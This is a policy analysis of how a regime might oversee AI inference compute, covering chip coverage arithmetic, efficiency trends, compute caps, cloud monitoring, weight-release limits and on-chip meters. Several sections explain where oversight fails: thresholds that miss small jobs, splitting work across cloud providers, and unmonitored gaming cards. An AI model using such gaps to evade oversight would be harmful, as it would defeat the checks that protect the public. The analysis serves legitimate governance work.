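Some harms need scale, such as attacking thousands of networks in the same week or matching the output of a large AI company's research staff. Let *A* be the number of agents the harm requires, *S* the world's stock of chips in H100-equivalents, and *a* the number of agents that one H100-equivalent can run. If a share *u* of the stock is uncovered, the uncovered chips can run *u* × *S* × *a* agents. To keep that number below *A*, the regime needs:

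- uncovered share < *A* ÷ (*S* × *a*)

Assume that the harm takes a million agents, the stock is 20 million and each H100-equivalent runs ten agents. The second line shows the result if each agent needs 100 times more inference, so that ten H100-equivalents are needed to run one agent:

- 1 million ÷ (20 million × 10) = 0.5%
- 1 million ÷ (20 million × 0.1) = 50%

The stock of AI chips is the estimate for the end of 2025. Ten agents per H100-equivalent is a compromise, because the newest racks ran more than 50 agents per chip in one test and an H200 ran fewer than two. The figure of one million agents is an illustration, since nobody knows how many a particular harm would take. If *A* is 1, the formula gives the one-copy result, and the regime can leave no more than a tenth of a chip uncovered.

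To keep the uncovered share below 0.5%, inspectors would have to find nearly every small cluster in the world. If the limit were 50%, they could inspect only the five largest American owners, which held about 71% of AI compute.

All the gaming cards that can run a 27-billion-parameter model could together run about ten million agents on it. If a model of that size could do the harm, a regime that covered every AI chip but no gaming cards would miss ten times the number of agents needed to do the harm. If each agent used 100 times as much inference, the cards could run only 100,000 agents, a tenth of the number needed.

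The formula is too strict in one respect and too lenient in another. It is too strict because it treats all uncovered hardware as if one organiser controlled it. That fits a government hiding its own chips, but not millions of gamers. If an organiser can gather only 1% of the uncovered hardware, the tolerable uncovered share rises a hundredfold, from 0.5% to 50%.

It is too lenient when the work can be spread over time. A million agents working for ten days do ten million agent-days of work, which about 27,000 agents can do in a year. At ten agents per H100-equivalent, they need only 2,700 H100-equivalents, or 0.014% of the stock. Research and planning can often be spread out this way, though attacks that must happen all at once can't.

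### Counting chips instead of shares

Multiplying the tolerable share by the total stock gives the amount of hardware that a regime can miss:

- uncovered H100-equivalents < *A* ÷ *a*

The formula no longer includes the world stock. Under the same assumptions, the regime can miss 100,000 H100-equivalents whether the world has 20 million or 200 million.

Scher and colleagues argue against a treaty that tracks new chips and ignores old ones, because the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. The case for ignoring old chips is that production is growing so fast that today's chips will soon be a small part of the total.

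Suppose a regime misses 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the stock, and then tracks every new chip. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, coverage rises from 99% to 99.94% after three years, even if the regime finds none of the missing chips. A regime with a percentage target would therefore appear to be succeeding, but the missing chips that still work could run as many agents as before, and more if the software improves.

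Scher and colleagues were writing about chips that might train a forbidden model, but their point applies at least as strongly to inference, where old chips stay useful longer.

### Ord's case for fewer copies

Ord argues that inference scaling reduces several dangers. If each copy of a new model needs 100 times more inference, the cluster that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies, so the model has less effect on the world when it is first ready. The developer could instead run the full number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei has estimated that AI systems work 10 to 100 times faster than people, so the slowed copies would match human speed at best and be ten times slower at worst.

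The cost of each task also rises. Ord suggests that the first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Governments and safety researchers might then have time to study such systems before companies could afford to use them widely.

Stolen weights would also be worth less, because a thief serving many customers would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the expense. Open-weight models would become less attractive for the same reason, which would reduce both their benefits and their risks.

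The exception, as before, is someone with only a few harmful tasks, who can get enough compute for the extra inference. Inference scaling therefore makes it harder to cause harms that need many agents and easier to cause some that need only one copy of the model.

Inference doesn't need one huge site, so as it grows, more companies in more places can supply it. Ord expects this to make customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls less effective. For harms at scale, a hundredfold rise in inference per agent would increase the amount of hardware a regime could acceptably miss, but it would probably also increase the amount the regime actually missed.

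### The falling cost of a fixed capability

A capability is most expensive to run when it first appears. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured how that cost changes afterwards by combining token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. This gave the full cost of running a test, which matters because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still be expensive per answer.

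They then fitted an equation of this form to the models that offered the best value at the time:

- log(price) = constant + *b* × (transformed score) + *c* × time

Prices for models with the same score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, as measured by the coefficient *c*. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because developers built larger models that reasoned for longer.

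Ord's argument describes the second trend and applies to harms that require the best model of the day, for which the number of agents per chip can fall from year to year. If the harm requires a fixed level of skill, the first trend matters more, and the number of agents per chip rises. At five- to tenfold a year, the first trend offsets a hundredfold rise in the cost of a task in two to three years.

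The price of a task can fall without a matching fall in the hardware it needs, because cheaper chips and stronger competition lower prices without letting any given chip run more agents. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which earn small margins because many companies can sell them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining fall in price, a factor of about three a year, to better algorithms. This figure is more relevant than the overall fall in price for chips already outside a regime's reach, because their owners can install a better model but can't upgrade the chips themselves.

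Other estimates of the fall in price are much higher. Ruiloba Portilla cites an Epoch AI range of 9 to 900 times a year, with a median of 50. Ruiloba Portilla's own median is 73. The weighted average is 32,000, but it drops to 27 without the group of results distorted by o1, which was unusually expensive. Gundlach and colleagues say their result is lower partly because they start later, after the steep early price cuts, and measure cost per test instead of cost per token.

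How fast prices fall also depends on how capable the model is. On the science test, the price of a score in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, while in the lowest band it fell 1.7-fold. If dangerous capabilities get cheaper as fast as scores in the highest band did, most of the protection from high inference costs will disappear soon after those capabilities arrive.

The next table assumes that the number of agents per H100-equivalent grows at the cautious threefold rate and that the stock of chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. It still assumes that the harm requires a million agents.

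| Year | Stock (H100-equivalents) | Agents per H100-equivalent | Tolerable uncovered share | Tolerable uncovered amount | Share if agents need 100× more inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 10 | 0.5% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 million | 30 | 0.07% | 33,000 | 7% |
| 2 | 125 million | 90 | 0.009% | 11,000 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 313 million | 270 | 0.001% | 3,700 | 0.1% |

By the third year, the regime can miss only about 460 eight-chip servers worldwide. If agents initially need 100 times more inference, the tolerable share falls about 2.3 years later and the tolerable amount about 4.2 years later. The second delay is longer because growth in the stock doesn't affect the tolerable amount.

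These trends probably can't continue for as long as the table assumes. Chip production can't grow 2.5-fold a year indefinitely, and a small model may never match a large one on every task. Slower growth in the stock of chips would make the percentages less demanding, but it wouldn't change the number of chips a regime can miss. Of the two trends, only efficiency gains reduce that number.

### How fast the training limit shrinks

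Efficiency also undermines limits on training. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the cluster that can train such a model in the same time shrinks threefold too. To give the same protection as 16 H100-equivalents do at the start, their draft's limit for unmonitored clusters would have to fall:

- after one year: 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5.3 H100-equivalents
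- after two years: 16 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.8
- after three years: 16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6
- after four years: 16 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.2

A high-end gaming card is about a third of an H100-equivalent, so after four years the regime would have to monitor single gaming cards. By then, training a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation models would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, close to the threshold below which the draft requires no approval.

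Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. If the trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

Steady progress would give some warning, but sudden progress might not. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would reduce the safe cluster size from 16 H100-equivalents to about two as soon as people learned of it. Another concern is that a method quite unlike today's deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

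They believe governments could verify a research ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Intelligence agencies could watch for violations, inspectors could interview researchers, and whistleblowers could come forward. The small number of experts is less reassuring if AI agents can do some of the research. A hidden cluster too small to train a forbidden model might still run agents that look for ways to train one with less compute, so gaps in inference coverage can weaken a limit on training.

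A research ban might also fail to prevent some gains in inference. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. Better scaffolding could therefore keep making existing models more useful, even if progress in training stopped.

### Is three times a year the right number?

The threefold estimate covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models existed. More recent estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed this relationship:

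- capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much capability a model gains from more compute, and *b* captures everything else, such as better algorithms and data. The average *k*, 0.168, was estimated from Meta's Llama models because those within each generation differ in compute but share the same training method. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The range for this factor is one to 50, mainly because *k* differed widely across the three generations of Llama.

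MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) takes a more direct approach, finding the models that reached each capability level with the least training compute and measuring how quickly that requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 60-fold. These figures include post-training and describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is the relevant measure for keeping a known capability out of reach. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold. The draft agreement with the threefold figure also comes from MIRI.

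Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and finds estimates of progress ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its author guesses ten and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish their training compute, and many trend lines are based on only a few models. One critic argued that an earlier estimate by the same author could be as much as nine times too fast. Tuning models to benchmarks would also make progress look faster than it is.

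Some of the apparent algorithmic progress may depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that newer methods have a greater advantage in larger runs. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of algorithmic progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. Epoch AI calculates from the same results that efficiency at 10²³ operations improved by a factor of 2.23 a year.

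If that is right, a treaty that stopped training runs from growing would also slow the gains in efficiency, even without a research ban. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for 10²³ is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They also leave out better data and post-training. Epoch AI thinks better data, including synthetic data and distillation, accounts for much of the recent progress. A small developer can benefit from such data by training on the outputs of a strong existing model, without doing a larger run.

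The table shows how quickly the 16-chip limit would shrink at each central estimate, taking a gaming card as a third of an H100-equivalent.

| Source | Yearly factor | Range given | Limit after two years | Time until the limit is one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, at 10²³ operations | 2.23 | – | 3.2 | 4.8 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | – | 1.8 | 3.5 years |
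| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1–50 | 0.44 | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 | 0.16 | 1.7 years |
| MIRI | 20 | 2–200 | 0.04 | 1.3 years |

The factors don't all measure the same thing, and small clusters might not get the full benefit of gains measured on large runs. But at every central estimate, the limit reaches a single gaming card within five years. The secure chips that could make monitoring easier would take longer, five and a half to eight years in total, according to the estimate Ansari cites.

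### Who gains from efficiency?

Falling compute requirements help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

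Because of the performance effect, the companies with the most compute usually stay ahead and are the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Their lead grows if they also increase their spending faster than others. It shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling, because once a model can do a task almost perfectly, further gains are of little use to the leader and everyone else can catch up.

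This means the coverage a regime needs depends on how long a capability has existed. When a dangerous ability first appears, only a handful of companies have it, and supervising their data centres is enough. As the access effect spreads the ability, the regime has to reach smaller and smaller owners. Pilz and colleagues therefore argue that oversight of the largest companies can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They want governments to use that time to prepare, which requires knowing what the leading companies have found.

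In their basic model, people can use only the models they train themselves, but they note that publishing a model's weights removes this barrier at once. People then need only the hardware to run it. In the measurements described earlier, open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly two to seven months on most comparisons, and in 2025 models that fit on one gaming card were six to 12 months behind. Unless developers stop releasing weights, covering a few companies may therefore be enough for only a year or less for many capabilities.

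### Can defenders make up the difference?

If the leading companies keep a large advantage, a regime can perhaps tolerate scattered misuse and rely on defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest the companies could use their better models to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do, or to detect disinformation. Even if attackers had equally good models, defenders could run many more copies. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners had about seven times the computing power of all capable consumer hardware, and their data centres run more agents per chip.

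This advantage should help most in cybersecurity, where both sides look for the same flaws. It would also reduce the coverage required, because attackers would need better models as the easy flaws disappeared. They would then have to pay the rising cost of frontier models instead of the falling cost of a fixed capability.

Defenders have to fix nearly every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that remains open. Suppose attackers find 20 serious flaws at random in a set of systems. If defenders have already fixed 95% of such flaws, the chance that at least one of the 20 still works is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 99% it is 18%, and at 99.9% it is 2%. In practice, both sides tend to find the easiest flaws first, which helps the defenders. More computing power helps defenders find flaws, but it doesn't make hospitals and small companies install the fixes.

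The attacks that GLM-5.3 built from published Firefox fixes show how much this delay matters. The defenders had found the flaws first, but users were still exposed until the update arrived. Scher and colleagues expect a similar period of exposure even where defence eventually wins, because attackers can use a new ability before defenders have strengthened every important system.

Pilz and colleagues note that a defensive system might also need access to sensitive networks and authority to act on them without waiting for a person, which creates its own risks. Protecting people from manipulation might involve monitoring their private messages. A society that relied on defence to avoid controlling hardware could still end up accepting a good deal of surveillance.

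Extra compute may help defenders less in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Running more copies of the defenders' model could speed up the search for a treatment, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. Pilz and colleagues instead suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures could lower the required coverage by making it harder for an attacker to get the physical materials needed to use a model's advice. A larger supply of chips for defenders would do much less to lower it.

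## How could a regime cover inference, and what would it cost?

A regime could cover inference at several points, from the rules that decide which models need testing to the chips that run the models. Most of these options work best on a few large companies and worst on someone running downloaded weights at home.

| Option | What it reaches | What it misses | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
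| Lower triggers, and tests with large inference budgets | New models that improve a lot with longer runs | Weights already released | Developers, including smaller ones |
| A cap on the rate of computation | Very large systems working on one problem | Harms that need fewer than about 100,000 H100s | Owners of the largest clusters |
| Duties on cloud companies | Rented chips and hosted models | Privately owned hardware | Cloud companies and their customers |
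| Limits on releasing weights | Every copy that people would have downloaded | Public weights, and releases from other countries | Open-model developers, researchers and users |
| Regulation of the developer as a company | Experiments and internal use as well as products | Small developers, and outsiders running open models | The largest AI companies |
| Controls built into chips | New AI chips, wherever they go | Chips already sold, and gaming cards | Chip companies and their customers |

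### Changing the trigger

Regulators could keep training compute as the trigger but set a lower threshold for models trained to reason at length. Ord suggests a second threshold of about 10²⁴ operations for such models, which would cover the example model at 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Ord also suggests basing the rules on what a model can do in tests that allow it a large inference budget.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes three requirements. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for one call to the model. They would run their dangerous-capability tests at that budget, and in high-risk uses they would keep full records of the model's reasoning for auditors. The EU's code of practice already asks evaluators to vary inference compute but gives no figure, so the declared maximum would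 supply one.

A limit per call does little to limit an agent's total token use, because a single task can involve hundreds of calls, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. An agent that makes 200 calls of 50,000 tokens each uses ten million tokens without exceeding a 50,000-token budget on any call. Evaluators would have to set the budget for the whole task.

Such tests take little compute by a developer's standards. Giving a model five attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would use about 18 billion tokens. For a model with 30 billion active parameters, that takes 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, or 1/2,500 of the compute in the example's training run. Time may be a bigger problem, since one attempt in Epoch AI's programming benchmark lasted 19 days.

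Open-weight models have no maximum budget to declare, so Caparelli Piochi asks only that developers disclose the relevant facts in the document published with the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, asking what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. One gaming card writing 64 tokens a second produces about a billion tokens in six months. An evaluator with a data centre could spend that many tokens much faster by running attempts in parallel, and so estimate what a patient person with one card could do.

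These tests can inform decisions only about models that a developer still controls. They also can't account for every future improvement in scaffolding, so Goemans and colleagues want developers to keep watching public benchmarks after release and retest when outsiders find a better technique.

### Aguirre's cap on speed

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute has proposed a direct limit on inference. Aguirre (2023) argued for closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than people. The current version of the essay sets out the limits in a chapter called *How to not build AGI*:

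- The total compute behind any output of an AI model may not exceed 10²⁷ operations.
- The rate of computation while a system produces its outputs may not exceed 10²⁰ operations per second.

Developers and operators would have to report models that exceed 10²⁵ total operations or 10¹⁸ operations per second. A system running at 10¹⁸ operations per second would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations.

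Aguirre chose compute for much the same reasons as Sastry and colleagues, because it is scarce and countable and few companies supply advanced chips. The limits are meant to stop runaway progress to superintelligence. Aguirre accepts that they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems, and would deal with those through licensing and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was not careless. Models at no more than a tenth of the caps could be exempt from strict liability.

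Aguirre's accounting is broader than the EU's. In the essay's *Appendixes*, he counts every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of any teacher model. The distilled version of the example model totals about 3 × 10²⁵ operations with its teacher included, so it would have to be reported but would be far below the cap.

At 16-bit precision, 10²⁰ operations per second is the peak speed of about 101,000 H100s. An agent running a model with 30 billion active parameters and writing 100 tokens a second needs only 6 × 10¹² operations per second:

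- agents at the cap: 10²⁰ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 17 million
- agents at the reporting level: 10¹⁸ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 170,000

Processing long prompts would reduce these numbers. Even so, the cap would allow a very large team of agents, and no one with a few servers would come near the reporting level. The cap limits the largest systems but does almost nothing about ordinary misuse.

It would matter a great deal which of Aguirre's two measures a law used. The main definition counts agents together if they exchange results, but it doesn't combine separate customers' conversations, because these don't affect each other's outputs. The other measure, an approximation, is the total speed of the cluster running the model, which would put many busy chatbots over the reporting level.

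A law would also need to specify numerical precision, or its reporting level could be wrong by a factor of four. Aguirre equates the level of 10¹⁸ operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of Nvidia's B200s. The H100 figure is right for 16-bit numbers. But a B200 performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so it would take about 444 of them to reach that level. The figure of 100 is about right only at 4 bits.

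Aguirre also admits that faster chips would make the limits apply to ever smaller clusters. The proposed international agency could lower the caps as algorithms improved, or raise them if developers could prove that larger systems were safe.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

People without their own chips have to rent them or use a hosted model, and either way a company has a record of them. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who use a lot of compute for AI. As Ansari describes the scheme, companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, included identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The remote-access bill that the House has passed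 could require export licences for some rentals.

Counting chip-hours is a good way to find large training runs. At half its peak speed, an H100 would take 5.6 million hours to do 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, so a warning at a tenth of that threshold would come after 560,000 chip-hours. A misuse job could be far smaller. Seven H100s running a trillion-parameter model at 140 tokens a second would write ten million tokens in 20 hours. That would use about 140 chip-hours, one four-thousandth of the amount that would trigger the warning.

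A lower warning level would include huge numbers of ordinary customers. Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for unusual patterns of inference, which might help detect a task such as searching code for vulnerabilities, but they doubt the pattern would stay unusual as more people run agents for long periods. A customer could also divide the work among several cloud companies, which would notice only if they shared customer information.

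Companies that host models have more information, because they handle the text itself. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days to look for abuse, according to Ansari, and Google keeps them for 90. Goemans and colleagues describe a system that would save and inspect logs only when a classifier detected signs of a particular misuse, such as developing a pathogen. They think this would work best combined with other checks, with closer inspection only if suspicious text coincided with a jump in compute and the customer had no verified legitimate purpose.

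Even a very accurate classifier would expose some innocent users. If a company receives a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flags one in 100,000, it would have 10,000 private exchanges to review every day. Suppose it also required a second, independent signal, a change in compute use, that occurs in one innocent request in 1,000. The number would fall to ten, but the system would miss attackers who kept their compute use steady.

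This kind of monitoring is also impossible when a customer rents bare chips and runs an open-weight model on them, unless the cloud company can see into the customer's work. Goemans and colleagues say this might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. They also question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

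Much of the technology already exists at the large providers. In a September 2026 survey of 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, Ansari found that 15 had a technical basis in commercial products. The survey's ratings don't cover consumer hardware. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself.

### Before the weights are public

The decision to publish a model's weights may be a regime's last practical point of control, because the developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.

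Aguirre would therefore not exempt open-weight models from safety rules, and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. Closed models need protection too, since a thief can copy their weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposed framework for Congress, calls on leading developers to secure their whole development environment against outsiders and insiders, share the details with a government agency on request, and test their defences regularly.

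A limit on release has the widest reach of the six options because it covers all the hardware that would have run the model, including gaming cards. It does not affect models that people already have. Its effect also depends on other countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. An American ban on releasing similar models would leave American users with the Chinese ones.

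In a milder version, governments would require a delay of at least six months between a strong model's first use and the publication of its weights. Defenders could use the hosted version during that time to find and fix flaws. This approach suits software vulnerabilities, but it would help much less against a biological threat if a countermeasure took years to develop.

Open research would lose the most. Outside researchers can examine a published model's weights, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments, but they can't do any of this through a chat interface. A company can also run an open model on confidential records without sending them to anyone. A regime could preserve some of these benefits by giving approved laboratories access to restricted weights, but someone would have to decide which laboratories to approve.

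### Regulating the company

Rules could apply to a developer as a whole, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rules might take effect when a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a threshold. They would cover the company's models and also its activities, such as how it protects secret algorithms and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems.

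A rule based on spending suits a company whose most consequential inference is internal. It would cover experiments, synthetic data and agents doing research, as well as the final training runs. Ord thinks this approach may become more attractive if developers use inference to improve unreleased models.

The difficulty is where to set the trigger. A trigger of $1 billion a year in spending on research and development compute would have covered OpenAI in 2024 but missed the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which each spent less than a quarter of that. Yet Z.ai later released GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. A trigger low enough to cover such companies would also cover more firms that build nothing dangerous.

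Goemans and colleagues regard company-level rules as a foundation for other rules. They warn that licensing could protect established companies from competitors and that internal safety procedures can become mere paperwork. When different parties develop a model, write its scaffolding and run it, no single company is responsible for the result.

### Controls inside chips

A chip could count its own operations and stop when its licence ran out. Ansari's hardware paper compares three ways to build such a meter. One spreads small security blocks across the chip, each checking the licence independently. With 10,000 blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, they would use up to 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A second puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and the outside world. The third, and cheapest, reuses performance counters that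 H100s already have.

On-chip controls could also limit which chips may connect to each other, or check where a chip is. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if a chip answers a signed message within ten milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the station that sent it. Location checks would help officials find smuggled chips without revealing anything about the chips' work.

Counting operations is much less useful against small-scale misuse. Generating ten million tokens with a model that has 30 billion active parameters takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about ten minutes of work for an H100 at peak speed. A licence for a full day of work would cover more than 140 such jobs. Officials could use the meter to check how much inference a chip had done, but not what the inference was for.

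The schedule is the main obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if chip companies began work on them at the end of 2026.

Even on the fastest schedule, the first metered chip would go on sale after 18 months, and most chips sold before then would have no meter. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year from about 50 million H100-equivalents, it would reach almost 200 million in that time. Those chips would stay useful for inference for years.

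Aguirre is more optimistic and argues that current chips already have the hardware for a first version and that software updates could provide many of the controls. The plan would require any fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second to get regular permission from a remote authority. That seems feasible for cloud companies that want to comply and depend on the manufacturer for support. But an owner could refuse the update, and Ansari considers the existing counters the weakest design against a determined owner, because software can access them and engineers built them to find faults.

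### What the 2026 American proposals cover

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI systems by what they can do. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gives no figure for training or inference compute. The ban would cover development and deployment, and a new federal department would monitor frontier systems at every stage.

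The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Reason argues that this would outlaw models already in use, since the bill's sponsors have said that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

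The word "possess" gives the bill the widest coverage of any proposal here. A person who had downloaded a model with a listed trait could break the law without running it, whatever hardware they owned, though finding such people would be a separate problem. Penalties run up to 20 years in prison and apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

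Sanders had introduced a simpler measure in March, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed a law on AI safety and prosperity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. This would limit new capacity for both training and inference, but existing centres would keep running and companies could still build abroad.

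In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace progress at the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic itself has adopted a 14-day wait.

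The waiting period restricts inference by purpose and time, not by the number of operations. The same model could answer customers' questions on the same chips from the first day. To enforce the rule, someone would have to know what the company's own staff and agents were using the model for, which is a good reason to combine the rule with evaluators who work inside the company.

Anthropic had published a more conventional plan in June that would regulate models according to their training compute. Quartz (2026) reports that it would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and let the government block dangerous deployments.

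The waiting period would not restrict people who run open-weight models outside the leading companies. In early December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading models, so by the end of a 90-day wait, outsiders might already be using a comparable open model for AI research. They would have far fewer chips, which would limit how much they could do with it.

### Costs to everyone else

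Records of a training run reveal a company's plans, while records of inference can reveal what millions of people told chatbots about their health, work and families. Ansari therefore considers privacy a sharper problem for inference than for training, and notes that the law on such monitoring is less developed than the technology. A regime could reduce the intrusion by collecting only customers' identities and their use of compute, but those records would reveal much less about whether anyone was misusing a model.

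Aguirre would limit oversight to measurements of chip use, with no direct access to data or models, and let the public inspect the monitoring software. This is reasonable for a limit on very large systems, because the regulator needs to know only total chip use. It wouldn't detect small-scale misuse, where total chip use is unremarkable and the evidence is in the text.

Covering personal computers would be harder still. About 5.3 million gaming cards can each run a capable agent, by the earlier rough estimate. If an inspector spent one hour on each and worked 1,750 hours a year, one round of visits would take about 3,000 inspectors a year. They would learn only what was on each computer that day. Continuous monitoring would replace the visits with government software on machines that also hold people's letters, photographs and bank details. Either policy would affect millions of people who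 bought the cards to play games.

Ordinary businesses would face smaller but more frequent burdens. A hospital or law firm may have promised not to let anyone else read its records, and some providers now offer to keep no logs for such customers. A rule requiring logs would end that option. A start-up that needs a hundred chips for a week might have to prove who owns it and explain its work before it could begin. If chips stopped whenever a licence expired, a failure at the licensing authority could interrupt work unrelated to advanced AI.

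Who bears the burden depends largely on how small a harm the regime tries to prevent. Supervising five or ten developers places little burden on the public. Checking cloud customers affects many businesses, and controlling inference on a single GPU affects anyone with a powerful computer.

### Preparing for widespread use

Society could instead accept that many people will have capable models and make the consequences less harmful. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this approach resilience. They argue that it is the most neglected defence against AI risks and must become central. They want a broad set of defences, and making models safe is only one of them. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly models improve. Narayanan and Kapoor made a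 related case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compared AI with electricity and the internet.

Resilience has a clear advantage over every control on hardware, because it doesn't depend on where the model ran. A patched computer resists an attack whether the model behind it ran in a data centre or on a gaming card. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous one without knowing whether a model helped to design it. Goemans and colleagues report that the US government's AI plan requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen their orders. The requirement doesn't cover privately funded buyers, which is an obvious gap.

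Slow institutions both support and weaken the argument. If organisations take years to adopt AI, many will also take years to adopt better defences. Resilience therefore needs early investment in the institutions slowest to change, such as hospitals and local governments, which would bear much of the cost.

Supporters of restriction reply that some dangers leave no time to adapt. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in a response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate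 an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The two camps disagree most about whether society could recover from the worst outcome. Better backups and faster patches help after a cyberattack, and defenders learn from each attack. But these measures would do little against a system that people could no longer control, which is the danger Lifland has in mind. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would overcome the human and institutional limits on what AI can do, so they think there would be more time to respond. Someone who accepts Lifland's view of superintelligence can still want resilience against smaller harms, since even a strict international agreement on new models would leave today's open-weight models in use.
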